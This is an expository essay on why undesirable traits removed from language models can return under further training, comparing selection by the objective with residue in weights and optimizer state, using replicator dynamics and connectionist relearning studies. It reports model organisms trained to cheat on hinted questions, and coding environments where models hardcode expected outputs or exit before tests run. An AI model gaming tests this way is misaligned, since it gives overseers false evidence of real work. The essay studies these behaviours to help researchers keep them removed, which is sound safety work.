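# When a removed trait returns under further training: selection by the objective or residue of the old trait

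## What it means for a removed trait to come back

Re-emergence, in machine learning, is the return of a trait to a trained system after its removal. A trait is anything measurable about what the system does, such as a capability to add numbers, a habit of flattering the user, or a disposition to respond to a cue in a certain way. Removal is any intervention after which the trait stops showing up in tests, whether or not the intervention erased its cause. Developers often want to remove a habit that an earlier stage of training produced, and the habit sometimes returns when training continues. The objective, meaning the loss or reward that training optimises together with the data or environment behind it, may select for the trait, in which case the trait will probably keep returning until somebody changes the objective. Alternatively, the removal may have left some residue of the trait,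 and a more thorough removal would have lasted. Biologists ask much the same question about organs that a lineage lost and regained, and psychologists ask it about habits that an animal unlearned and resumed.

He, Jiang and colleagues provide a simple case in *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Their exploit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the hint but switches to the planted answer with it. The rate was 26.1% for the original model and 70.3% for the cheating model. Training on hinted questions with correct answers lowered it to 6.0%. The rate rose again when they trained the model further on the kind of data that had taught it to cheat, and it rose more when they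 used more examples. It also rose, to 11.5%, when the further training used 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints.

The trait's return after training on hint-following examples teaches us nothing new about the objective. The objective was to imitate the examples, and anyone who read them before training could have seen that they followed hints. The rise after training on unrelated data is more interesting, because those examples gave the model no obvious reason to follow hints. But the 11.5% exploit rate is still well below the 26.1% of the original model, which nobody had taught to cheat. The exploit rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the implanted habit was resurfacing or the model was returning to the way it behaved before the experiment.

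### How training adds and removes traits

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

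θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights (and, in most modern optimisers, on running averages of recent slopes). Two networks that behave alike but have different weights can therefore develop differently under identical further training. This is how a removed trait can affect the results of further training even after it has vanished from behaviour.

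Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset consists of prompts x with example answers y. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss as the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. The loss is low when the model reproduces the examples. The formula is the same whether a feature of the examples was intended or was an accident of how they were collected.

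Reinforcement learning does without example answers. The model produces its own, and a reward function scores them. A common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of answers, 64 in that work, and each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

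Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of four has one correct answer with reward 1 and three wrong ones with reward 0. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal from the reward fades. GRPO can't reinforce a removed trait that never appears in the samples, however well the reward function would score it, so whether the trait returns depends partly on whether removal left it in one answer in a hundred or one in a billion.

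The GRPO objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. If that earlier version still had the trait, the penalty pushes the model back toward the trait, even when the reward doesn't depend on it.

The same tools can also remove a trait. He and colleagues fine-tuned their cheating model on honest answers, and separately ran GRPO with a reward against cheating. They also tried unlearning, which means trying to make a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour. They used its crudest form, gradient ascent, which flips the sign in the update rule so that each step makes the unwanted examples less likely. Other methods change the network directly. Ablation switches off chosen internal units, or sets them to a constant, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Pruning permanently deletes weights, often the smallest ones. These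 methods target parts of the network, while fine-tuning targets its behaviour, but neither approach guarantees that the cause is gone. The network may well have a second route to the same behaviour that the researchers didn't find.

Many of the experiments use model organisms, a term from biology that He and colleagues use for models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault so that they can study it under controlled conditions. Because the researchers know exactly what they trained into the model and when, model organisms are useful for studying what a removal leaves behind. They are less useful for studying selection, because a fault learned from hand-made examples may be one that no ordinary objective would have produced.

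### Required, favoured, correlated and neutral traits

Whether an objective selects for a trait depends on the trait's payoff advantage, which is the expected reward of behaving with the trait minus the expected reward of behaving without it, all else equal. For a loss, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed. A positive payoff advantage can mean different things.

A trait is required if no system of the given kind can reach the best score without it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment that comes close to requiring a trait. It contains 103 coding problems whose test cases the researchers had made incorrect, so a program that solves the problem as stated should fail. The environment has two loopholes: a program can exit before any test runs, or it can recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. Some form of cheating seems to be required for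 a top score, but exiting early is not, since hardcoding the outputs scores just as well. Whether a trait counts as required depends on how broadly one describes it, so a claim that an objective requires a trait should describe the trait narrowly enough to check.

A favoured trait is one that training increases from a given starting point, even if equally good solutions without it exist. For example, a task might include hints that are usually right. A model that can't solve the questions gains a lot by following the hints, while a model that solves every question gains nothing and loses when a hint is wrong. Both models have the same objective and the same best possible score, which a model can reach while ignoring the hints. Researchers call such a solution a trait-free optimum. Training may not reach it, because a weak model may settle into following hints long before it learns to solve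 the questions, and may do so again after the habit has been trained out.

Correlated traits rise because they occur alongside something else that the objective rewards. In the basic form of GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) receives the same advantage. If correct answers happen to open with a cheerful phrase more often than wrong ones do, training reinforces the phrase as much as the algebra. A correlated trait can rise even if it lowers the reward itself. Suppose careful working adds two points to an answer, rambling subtracts one, and the model always produces both or neither. Rambling answers then score one point higher on average, so training makes rambling more common.

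A neutral trait neither raises the reward nor is linked to another trait that does. British or American spelling in a maths answer is probably neutral when the reward depends only on the final number. Neutral traits still become more or less common during training because each batch of samples has accidental patterns, so a removed one can come back in a single run by chance.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

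In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish favoured traits from correlated ones. The toy is a closed container with several levels, and the holes in each floor are narrower than those in the floor above. It holds balls of different sizes, and each size has its own colour. In the version retold in Luque's *From Toys to Games* (2016), the smallest balls are green, and they are at the bottom after a good shake. There was selection of green balls, because they got through the holes, but the selection was for small size, because that is what let them through.

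Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. Selection for a trait means that having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, while selection of a trait means only that organisms with it have higher average fitness than organisms without it. The same distinction applies when rewards replace survival. There is selection of a trait when answers that have it score better on average, and selection for it when the trait is what raises the score. The word "selection" alone can hide the difference, and according to *The natures of selection*, Sober himself moves between variation in fitness and selection for properties. For a removed trait, selection for is the sense that matters, because somebody who wants to keep the trait out needs to know which part of the objective to change.

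Sober wrote the 2008 article in reply to Jerry Fodor. Fodor had argued that when two traits always occur together, only a conscious chooser or a law of nature could make it true that selection was for one of them, and that evolution has neither. Sober answers that selection is for the trait that causes the success. If every small ball in a box is green, the balls that fall through a small hole will all be green, but they get through because they are small. His answer also suggests an experiment, in which we add a large green ball and a small red one and shake the box again.

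A blog post on the philosophy of biology, *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), objects that the distinction lies in the observer's description, and that nobody can justifiably say which trait was selected for without a major study of the case. This seems a fair warning about fieldwork, but the objection is much weaker for trained models, where the experimenter can usually edit the trait out of an answer, leave the rest alone and run the reward function again. It is somewhat stronger when the reward comes from human judges or another neural network, because an edit may then change the score in unintended ways. It applies fully to traits that don't affect behaviour during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can come from different motivations and lead to very different behaviour later. A reward computed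 from behaviour can't select between two dispositions that always produce the same answers in training.

The toy is misleading in one respect, because its balls pass or fail and never change. Luque argues that selection needn't work as a filter, and gives the example of an island with plenty of food, where every bird survives and breeds but the pair with the faster metabolism leaves more offspring, so its genes spread. Neural networks differ from the toy even more, because a gradient step changes the network, which may then give answers that no earlier version would have given. So the useful quantity is how much each update changes the probability of the trait, which depends on the current weights as well as the reward.

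### Rival explanations of a return

One explanation is selection, in which training brings the trait back because it raises the score. There are at least four other explanations, and several can apply to the same case.

The removal may have left a latent residue: anything in the weights, internal representations or optimiser's running averages that makes the trait easier to regain. Fine-tuning against a behaviour can train a network to suppress it without removing the mechanism that produces it. Further training on almost anything may then disrupt the suppression. If residue explains the return, the trait should come back faster in a system that once had it than in a comparable system that never did, and it may come back even when the further training does not reward it.

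The new training data may show the trait directly, as when He and colleagues trained their model on hint-following examples a second time. Strictly speaking, the objective does select for the trait here, since it rewards imitating whatever is in the examples. But it rewards the trait only because the trait is in the dataset, so the trait's return is no evidence that it would help with the task the dataset was meant to teach. The harder cases are those where a few examples of the trait go unnoticed among a million others.

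Learners also tend to settle on simple or familiar solutions over others that score equally well, and for a language model the familiar ones are those of pre-training. Ji and colleagues report that fine-tuned models drift back towards their pre-training behaviour under further fine-tuning, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theoretical argument treats the model as a compressor of several datasets at once. If training on a small extra dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each original dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to the size of that original dataset. If the pre-training text were a thousand times larger than the alignment data (the data meant to make the model behave well), the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text. The derivation assumes joint training on all the data, while real fine-tuning comes afterwards,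 so the exact ratio is less reliable than the prediction that the fit to the smaller dataset worsens faster.

They also found that models with deeper alignment training returned faster, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this result. It is surprising, because more training against a trait might be expected to keep it away for longer. However, the tests used reverse fine-tuning, on data that push towards the unaligned behaviour, so they don't separate the effect of familiarity with that behaviour from the effect of demonstrating it directly.

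Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest another way a solution could be familiar. In their account, language models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, training against a trait might change which character appears and leave the others available. The difference between this kind of familiarity and residue matters for experiments. Every model with the same pre-training has this familiarity, including one that never had the trait implanted or removed, whereas only a model with that history has residue.

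Finally, the measurement may be at fault. The trait may never have gone, if the test after removal was too narrow to catch it, or it may have gone only because removal damaged the model's general ability to answer. When He and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the exploit rate fell from 71.9% to 0.3%, but accuracy on hinted questions was also 0.3%, so the model rarely gave either the right answer or the planted one. They note that gradient ascent made the responses incoherent. Further training that only repaired the model's ability to answer could make hint-following seem to return.

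The rise from 6.0% to 11.5% on GPT-OSS-20B could easily be due to chance because the sample is small. The test has 200 questions, and the rate counts only those that the model gets right without the hint. Going by the reported accuracies, the rates correspond to about 7 of 116 questions before and 12 of 107 after.

### How much a bare return shows

All of these explanations predict the same thing, that the trait comes back, and this is why the observation by itself is weak evidence. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write S for the hypothesis that the objective selects for the trait (with or without residue) and R for the observed return. Then

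P(S | R) = P(R | S) P(S) / [P(R | S) P(S) + P(R | not S) P(not S)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that P(S), the probability that the objective selects for the trait, is 0.5 before the experiment. If the objective does select for the trait, the probability of a return is 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is still 0.7, because residue, familiar solutions and stray examples are all common. By Bayes' rule, a return raises P(S) from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56.

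A control could be a second run with the same further training, except that the trait no longer earns any reward. If the trait returns only in the main run, the probability of that combined result without selection might be only 0.1, because residue would have brought the trait back in both runs. If the probability of the result with selection is still 0.9, and selection had a starting probability of 0.5, the probability of selection becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.9. The increase from adding the control comes entirely from the lower probability of the result without selection.

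Under the original figures, a trait that stays away tells the researcher more than one that returns. The probability of no return is 0.1 with selection and 0.3 without it, so the rule takes 0.5 down to 0.25, a much larger move than the one from 0.5 to 0.56. (An early end to training, or a trait too rare for the new training to sample, would raise the 0.1 and weaken this.)

Repeating the uncontrolled experiment helps only a little, because the runs aren't independent. If they were, ten returns in ten runs would raise the probability to about 0.92. But most of the 0.7 reflects uncertainty about whether this removal leaves a residue in this model. If it does, the trait will come back in all ten runs for the same reason, so the tenth return adds almost no evidence to the first.

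## A model of return: starting level, payoff and later training

The rival explanations all predict that a removed trait will return, but not all with the same time course. Residue should give the trait a higher starting level, while a payoff advantage should make it keep growing. Evolutionary game theory has a standard equation for this kind of growth, which is simple enough to solve by hand when there are only two options.

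### Growth from a starting level

Let p be the share of a system's answers that show the trait, and D the trait's payoff advantage. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the replicator equation, in which an action's share of a population grows at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the action's payoff and the average payoff. If the only options are having the trait and lacking it, the gap is (1 − p)D, since a fraction p of the answers behind the average already have the trait. The equation becomes

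dp/dt = p(1 − p)D

Growth is slow while the trait is rare, and slow again when almost every answer has it. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), behave more simply. They are zero when p is one half and about −4.6 when p is 1%. A small change in p changes them by 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as much, which cancels the p(1 − p) in the equation, so the log-odds rise at the constant rate D:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + Dt

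Here p₀ is the share of answers showing the trait when training resumes, and t is the number of steps, with the learning rate set to 1. Plotted against steps, the log-odds form a straight line, with its starting point set by the residue and its slope by the objective. The trait appears in half of all answers when the log-odds reach zero, after ln((1 − p₀) / p₀) / D steps.

If removal left the trait in 1% of answers and D is 0.1, the trait takes about 46 steps to reach one half. If a more thorough removal had left it in one answer in a million, it would take about 138 steps, so making the trait 10,000 times rarer only triples the delay. But the trait also takes about 138 steps to climb from 1% to one half if D is 0.0333. Somebody who knows only that the trait took 138 steps can't tell a thorough removal with a strong payoff from a superficial removal with a weak one.

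Measurements during training can distinguish the two cases. At step 46, the thoroughly removed trait appears in about 0.01% of answers, and the superficially removed one in about 4.5%. Two accurate measurements determine the slope and starting point of the line, and a third is enough to check that it is straight.

The same arithmetic can compare this system with one that never had the trait. If the system that never had it shows the trait in one in a million answers, and the system that lost it shows it in 1%, the removal left a head start of 92 steps at D = 0.1. Quicker relearning is therefore evidence of residue rather than selection, because D is the same for both systems.

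If D is zero, the line is flat, and a trait left in 1% of answers stays at 1% however long training goes on. So in this model, residue can speed up a return but can't cause one. In real networks, residue can cause a return, and this is probably the model's most important flaw.

### Timing under different learning rules

The replicator equation is exact for a learning rule called the natural policy gradient, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses its outputs. This rule measures the size of a step by how far those probabilities move, rather than by how far the weights move, as an ordinary gradient step does. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the result of many natural gradient steps in closed form. An output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its summed payoffs,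 each multiplied by the learning rate. With fixed payoffs, the odds of the trait grow by the same factor at every step, so their logarithm follows the straight line above.

Language models usually train with other rules. They compute a score, or logit, for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture of fixed policies with one logit for each. Under plain policy gradient, a policy's logit changes at a rate equal to its share times its advantage over the average. It follows that the log-odds of a trait rise at 2p(1 − p)D instead of D, which is close to zero when the trait is rare. The number of steps to reach one half becomes

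[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2D)

For small p₀, the 1/p₀ term outweighs the rest, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/p₀. With D = 0.1, the trait takes about 541 steps to return from 1% and about five million from one in a million. Thorough removal delays the return far more here than under the replicator equation.

A result in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why. One update on a sampled token changes the token's probability in proportion to its current probability. A rare trait is therefore hard to reinforce, because training seldom samples it and each sample changes its probability only slightly.

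Hennes and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to illustrate the problem. A player gains 1 by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time tails becomes the better choice, policy gradient has made it rare, so it recovers slowly. A trait that long training has suppressed is in much the same position. When the researchers added an action that always loses, the player's total shortfall against always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. Under Hedge, which is equivalent to a discrete-time version of the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant.

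The methods in common use fall between these extremes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider rewards that only distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and show that each method climbs its own function of the probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, climbs the probability itself. GRPO approximately climbs the arcsine of its square root, and rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, approximately climbs its logarithm. If an answer is correct exactly when it has the trait, these functions imply the following numbers of steps to reach one half, with a learning rate of 1:

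| Method | From 1 in 100 | From 1 in 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 2.8 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Natural policy gradient | 4.6 | 13.8 | 3 |
| GRPO | 9.8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| REINFORCE | 54 | 500,000 | 9,200 |

Only the ratios are comparable across methods, since in practice each method has its own learning rate. The figures for GRPO and rejection sampling also assume a very large number of samples per question. With 64 samples, a trait with a frequency of one in a million is nearly always missing from the group, and GRPO needs about 63,000 steps instead of 1,000 under Davis and Recht's exact formula.

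A researcher therefore has to know the learning rule to estimate D from a curve. Under plain policy gradient, the log-odds of a rare trait curve upwards even if D is constant, while 1/p falls steadily by about 2D per step.

### Where the model fails in neural networks

The model assumes a fixed set of behaviours and lets training change only their proportions. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to approximate this. Half of its examples came from "Alice", who answers multiple-choice questions marked A and refuses those marked B, and half from "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on questions marked B, although the questions were otherwise identical. The original model had scored 65%, so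 reinforcement learning seems to have changed how often each behaviour appeared without much changing either one. But the researchers had built in and named both behaviours, and an ordinary network does not have such a clearly defined set.

The 40% starting accuracy is a reason to measure p carefully. A model that answers as Alice half the time should start at about half its final accuracy. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to testing at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, as expected. The distortion could be worse for a removed trait. At temperature zero, a trait that would appear in 1% of answers under ordinary sampling may look as absent as one that would appear in one in a million, and placing the starting point of the line requires telling them apart.

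A single p also averages over differences among prompts. A trait in 1% of answers could be in 1% of the answers to every prompt, or in half of the answers to one prompt in fifty. In the second case, the trait can soon appear in nearly all answers to those few prompts, and the average then stalls near 2% unless the trait spreads to other prompts. The log-odds of the average wouldn't follow a straight line even if the log-odds for each prompt did.

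D needn't stay constant either. In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on whether the system follows it up well, which it may not yet have learned to do. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the logit of the best action keeps falling for a long initial period, until training has progressed enough in other parts of the task. Someone who stopped training during that period would conclude that the objective selects against the action. In tasks like this, a trait's failure to return is much weaker evidence against selection than in the simple model.

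Barzdukas and colleagues regard their mixture as a special case of the behavioral selection model, an account of how training favours motivations that lead to well-rewarded behaviour. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that model leaves out how a system's own reflection affects its motivations. The replicator equation leaves this out too. A system that reasons about its goals could presumably regain or drop a disposition for reasons that have little to do with the disposition's past payoff.

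### What past training leaves and what later training does with it

In the replicator model, p and the rewards determine a system's future, but real networks with the same p and rewards can still differ in their weights and in the optimiser's running averages. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes transport, which is what the trainer's state carries forward from earlier data, from valuation, which is the effect on behaviour that later training gives to what was carried forward.

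Xu studied subliminal trait transfer, in which a student model picks up a disposition from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs don't express it. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One copy trained on bare numbers from a teacher biased towards owls, and a matched copy trained on numbers from the unbiased model. After a few updates, both copies went through the same further training without the owl signal.

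The optimiser was AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight. The first moment, m, averages recent gradients and sets the direction of the next step. The second moment, v, averages their squares and scales the step. Together with the weights w and some bookkeeping, such as a step counter, they make up the trainer's state. Xu's identity for the total effect of the owl signal on the final behaviour is

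O(+1) − O(−1) = ∫ Σₜ ⟨λₜ(α), dₜ(α)⟩ dα, with α running from −1 to +1

- α is the strength of the signal. At −1 the student trains on the neutral numbers and at +1 on the owl teacher's numbers, and values in between blend the two gradients.
- O(α) is the behaviour score at the end of training with signal strength α. It is the log-probability of a target answer, such as "owl", minus that of a reference answer, over a fixed set of prompts.
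- dₜ is the change in the gradient at step t per unit of α, for a given trainer state.
- λₜ is the change in the final score per small nudge to the gradient at step t, given all the training that follows.
- ⟨λₜ, dₜ⟩ is their inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. It is positive if the signal nudges the gradient in a direction that later training turns into a higher score.

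The sum covers every step of training, and the integral accounts for the fact that λₜ and dₜ can change with the strength of the signal. The identity follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, so it holds for any sufficiently smooth training process, and the experiments do not test it. It is useful because it separates the push that the data gave, d, from what the rest of training does to that push, λ.

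An approximate version covers differences that the trainer has already stored when the signal stops. Let A be the difference between the two trainers' states at that moment, and let c be the sensitivity of the final score to each part of the state under a particular course of further training. The eventual effect is then roughly the inner product of c and A. In an invented example where the state has only two numbers and A is (2, −1), the same residue has an effect of +1 under further training with c = (1, 1), 0 with c = (1, 2), and −1 with c = (−1, −1).

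To find where the trainer stores the difference, Xu copied w, m, v or a combination of them from the student with the owl signal into its matched neutral copy, then gave every hybrid the same further training. Transplanting m alone left the weights and outputs unchanged at first, but the weights and internal activity drifted away from those of the neutral copy during training. Transplanting w and m together reproduced nearly all of the eventual difference in the weights, with a squared error about 0.5% as large as the error from predicting no difference. This transplant did better than any other partial transplant in all 14 combinations of random seed and further training.

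A removal could therefore pass every behavioural test, and even leave weights identical to those of a clean model, while some of the trait's history survived in the optimiser. That history fades quickly from the first moment, which kept 90% of its value at each step in Xu's main setup. Less than 1% of an old gradient would remain there after 44 steps, though by then it would already have affected the weights. Resetting the optimiser when training resumes should clear the history stored there, but it would not remove residue already in the weights. Xu cites work by Sevetlidis and Pavlidis in which the memory effect collapsed after such a reset.

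Xu also proves that, in exact arithmetic, two different trainer states never become identical under the same further AdamW updates, so residue never completely disappears. But the proof doesn't set a minimum for the residue's size or its effect on behaviour, so it gives little reason to expect the trait to return.

In the valuation experiments, students with and without the owl signal both went through three courses of further training, in seven runs with different random seeds. Xu measured the signal's effect by subtracting the neutral student's final score from the owl student's after the same further training, which cancels whatever that training does by itself. The average effects were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. The training that gave +0.008 left a sizeable stored difference in the weights, but that difference no longer mattered for the score.

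Xu designed these three courses to have contrasting effects, so they are good evidence that the sign can flip but poor evidence of how often it does. A separate test used ordinary further training, with six random data schedules for each of seven seeds. The approximate formula, which has no fitted parameters, gave the right sign for the average effect in all 42 cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right in 29. But using the formula requires knowing what further training will consist of. When Xu gave it only the first four of the eight remaining updates, there was no seed in which it beat all three simple baselines. Someone inspecting a model just after removal would have even less information, unless they already knew the data to come.

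These results come from one author's experiments on models with 135 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The further training in the main tests lasted only 8 or 16 updates, and the traits were subliminal preferences for things like owls and colours. Xu stopped the source of the trait but never trained against the trait itself, so a trait that developers have suppressed might behave differently. The designed courses kept the same order on Llama-3.2-1B, with smaller average effects of −0.131, −0.017 and +0.090, but the sign was not stable in experiments on TinyLlama. The formula also became unreliable when Xu used fewer than about 1,000 of the owl teacher's examples.

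Still, the results undermine a simple reading of the straight line, because residue can affect the slope as well as the starting point. In Xu's ordinary runs, past training affected the direction of later behaviour even though the later data contained no owl signal. A trait can therefore rise without a payoff advantage. Residue doesn't guarantee that the trait will return, however, because the same residue can raise the trait under one dataset and lower it under another.

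### From a local advantage to a requirement

Even if controls have ruled out residue and the other explanations, a return shows at most that the trait had a positive payoff advantage, D, near the point where training resumed. It does not show that the objective requires the trait, because D compares answers with the trait only to the other answers the system gives at the time, and a requirement would also have to hold against answers the system has never produced.

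Suppose a model can guess, follow a hint or solve the question, and these strategies earn average rewards of 0.25, 0.8 and 1. After hint-following is removed, the model guesses 98.9% of the time, follows hints 1% of the time and solves the question 0.1% of the time. Under the replicator equation, hint-following peaks at 47% of answers at about step 11, then falls to 2.4% by step 30 as solving takes over. If the experiment ended at step 11, hint-following would seem to have returned strongly, even though the best strategy under this objective ignores hints.

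The detour can last much longer under plain policy gradient. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, where the worst action starts with 94% of the probability. When the best action started at 5% and the middle action at 1%, training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. When they swapped these two shares, training first moved towards the middle action and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. If the removed trait were that middle action, its return could easily be mistaken for something the objective requires.

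A trait can also take over when an equally good alternative is available from the start. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy earns less, plain policy gradient keeps widening the ratio between the tied policies, favouring the one that started with the larger share. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers, an equally rewarded policy without the trait produces 2%, and the remaining 88% score worse. By their equations, when the trait has reached 91% of answers, the alternative has about 2.2%. Since both policies earn the same reward, the trait wins because of its larger starting share. Under the natural policy gradient, the ratio would stay at five to one.

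Something similar seems to have happened in one of their experiments on language models. They mixed three policies that answer questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse questions with later labels. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples, respectively. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025. The policies that stop at 2025 and 2026 both answer those questions, so the reward did not favour either, but the one that stops at 2025 ended up with 81% of the probability. The model therefore still refused most questions labelled 2026, although it had not been rewarded for refusing them. When the researchers then trained it on those questions, the probability of the policy that answers them rose to 96%.

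## Experiments that damage a network and retrain it on the same task

In the replicator model, a trait with no payoff advantage stays at the level where removal left it, but real networks can regain an ability that the new training doesn't reward. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, credit Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) with the first description of this effect. In a modern re-implementation, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, a small network learns 20 random pairings of three-letter words with meanings and then loses half of its weights. Retraining on 18 of the pairings also restores some accuracy on the other two.

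### Recovery of items left out of retraining

Hinton and Plaut trained a network on 100 random pairs of strings, each made of ten 0s and 1s. They then trained it on five new pairs, which disrupted what it had learned, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in retraining, performance on the 50 pairs they left out improved almost as much as performance on the 50 they retrained. The result was similar when they retrained only 10. Each connection in their network had a second, fast-changing weight, which let old memories return temporarily, but their explanation of the recovery doesn't depend on these extra weights.

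The explanation is that the network stores every pairing across the same weights. Learning the five new pairings moves those weights away from values that suited all 100, and practising any of the old ones pushes them part of the way back. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network, in which the inputs connect directly to a single output and random noise disturbs the weights after learning. If the network practises pairing A in very small steps, pairing B improves by a fraction of what practising B itself would achieve. On average, the fraction is

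(share of inputs on in both A and B)² / (share on in A × share on in B)

In random strings, half of the inputs are on in each string and a quarter are on in both, so the fraction is 0.25. It is positive because the errors on A and B have a common cause. If noise made a shared weight too large, both answers came out too high, so correcting one helps correct the other. When the network practises k pairings, each left-out pairing gains 0.25k and each practised one gains 1 + 0.25(k − 1). At the start of retraining, the left-out pairings improve 94% as fast as the practised ones if there are 50 practised pairings, and 77% as fast if there are 10.

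The retraining loss has no term for the left-out pairings, so the objective doesn't select for them. They come back because earlier training tied them to the pairings that the loss does cover. Residue therefore causes their return, provided that they improve because the network was once trained on them. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) measures the effect as the error on left-out pairings before retraining minus the error afterwards. That difference could include ordinary generalisation. For instance, the network might learn during retraining how many 1s a typical answer contains, which would help even if it had never been trained on the left-out pairings.

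*Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) reports that in networks with hidden units (units between the input and the output), left-out items recovered even without generalisation. When the conditions of learning changed, the amount of recovery changed along with the distance the weights moved back towards their old values. This is good evidence for Hinton and Plaut's explanation, at least in small networks with random pairings.

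In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) taught a network of the same size 100 pairings, disturbed it by training it on five new ones, and then trained it on another five, none of which came from the original 100. After one pass through the last set, performance on the original 100 had improved in 241 of 380 runs, or 63%. By the sixth pass, fewer than half of the runs still showed an improvement. When Harvey and Stone disturbed the weights with random noise instead, 65% of the runs improved after one pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

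Their explanation is geometric. The old solution is a point A, and the disturbed network is a point B on a sphere centred on A. New training moves the network towards another point C. Unless B lies on the cap of the sphere that faces C, the line from B to C passes through the sphere, so the network at first moves closer to A. If C is ten times as far from A as B is, this cap takes up 47% of a circle in two dimensions, but only about 0.1% of a sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Their network had about 2,100 weights, so by this argument almost every run should have improved.

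The actual effect was much weaker, and Harvey and Stone give plausible reasons. Training doesn't move in a straight line, and a task usually has many solutions, so the network may move toward a nearby one. They also mention Hinton's suggestion that part of the recovery may be an artefact, because the new training might make outputs less extreme, which can lower the squared error without restoring any memory.

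He and colleagues trained a cheating habit out of a model, but its exploit rate rose slightly after further training on unrelated reasoning examples. If the rise wasn't chance, it might be a modern case of the same effect. But in Harvey and Stone's experiments, the recovery was brief when training had caused the disturbance, as it had here. A lasting return after unrelated training would need another explanation.

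The location of the damage also affects recovery. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, used a network that read 40 short words and produced their meanings as sets of features. One part turned letters into a rough meaning, and another part cleaned up that meaning. Plaut cut connections in one part or the other until the network read about 20% of the words correctly, then retrained it on half of the words. After damage to the clean-up part, accuracy on the words left out of retraining rose from 20% to 68%. After damage to the part nearer the letters, those words didn't improve, and the retrained words took more than twice as many passes to reach 90%.

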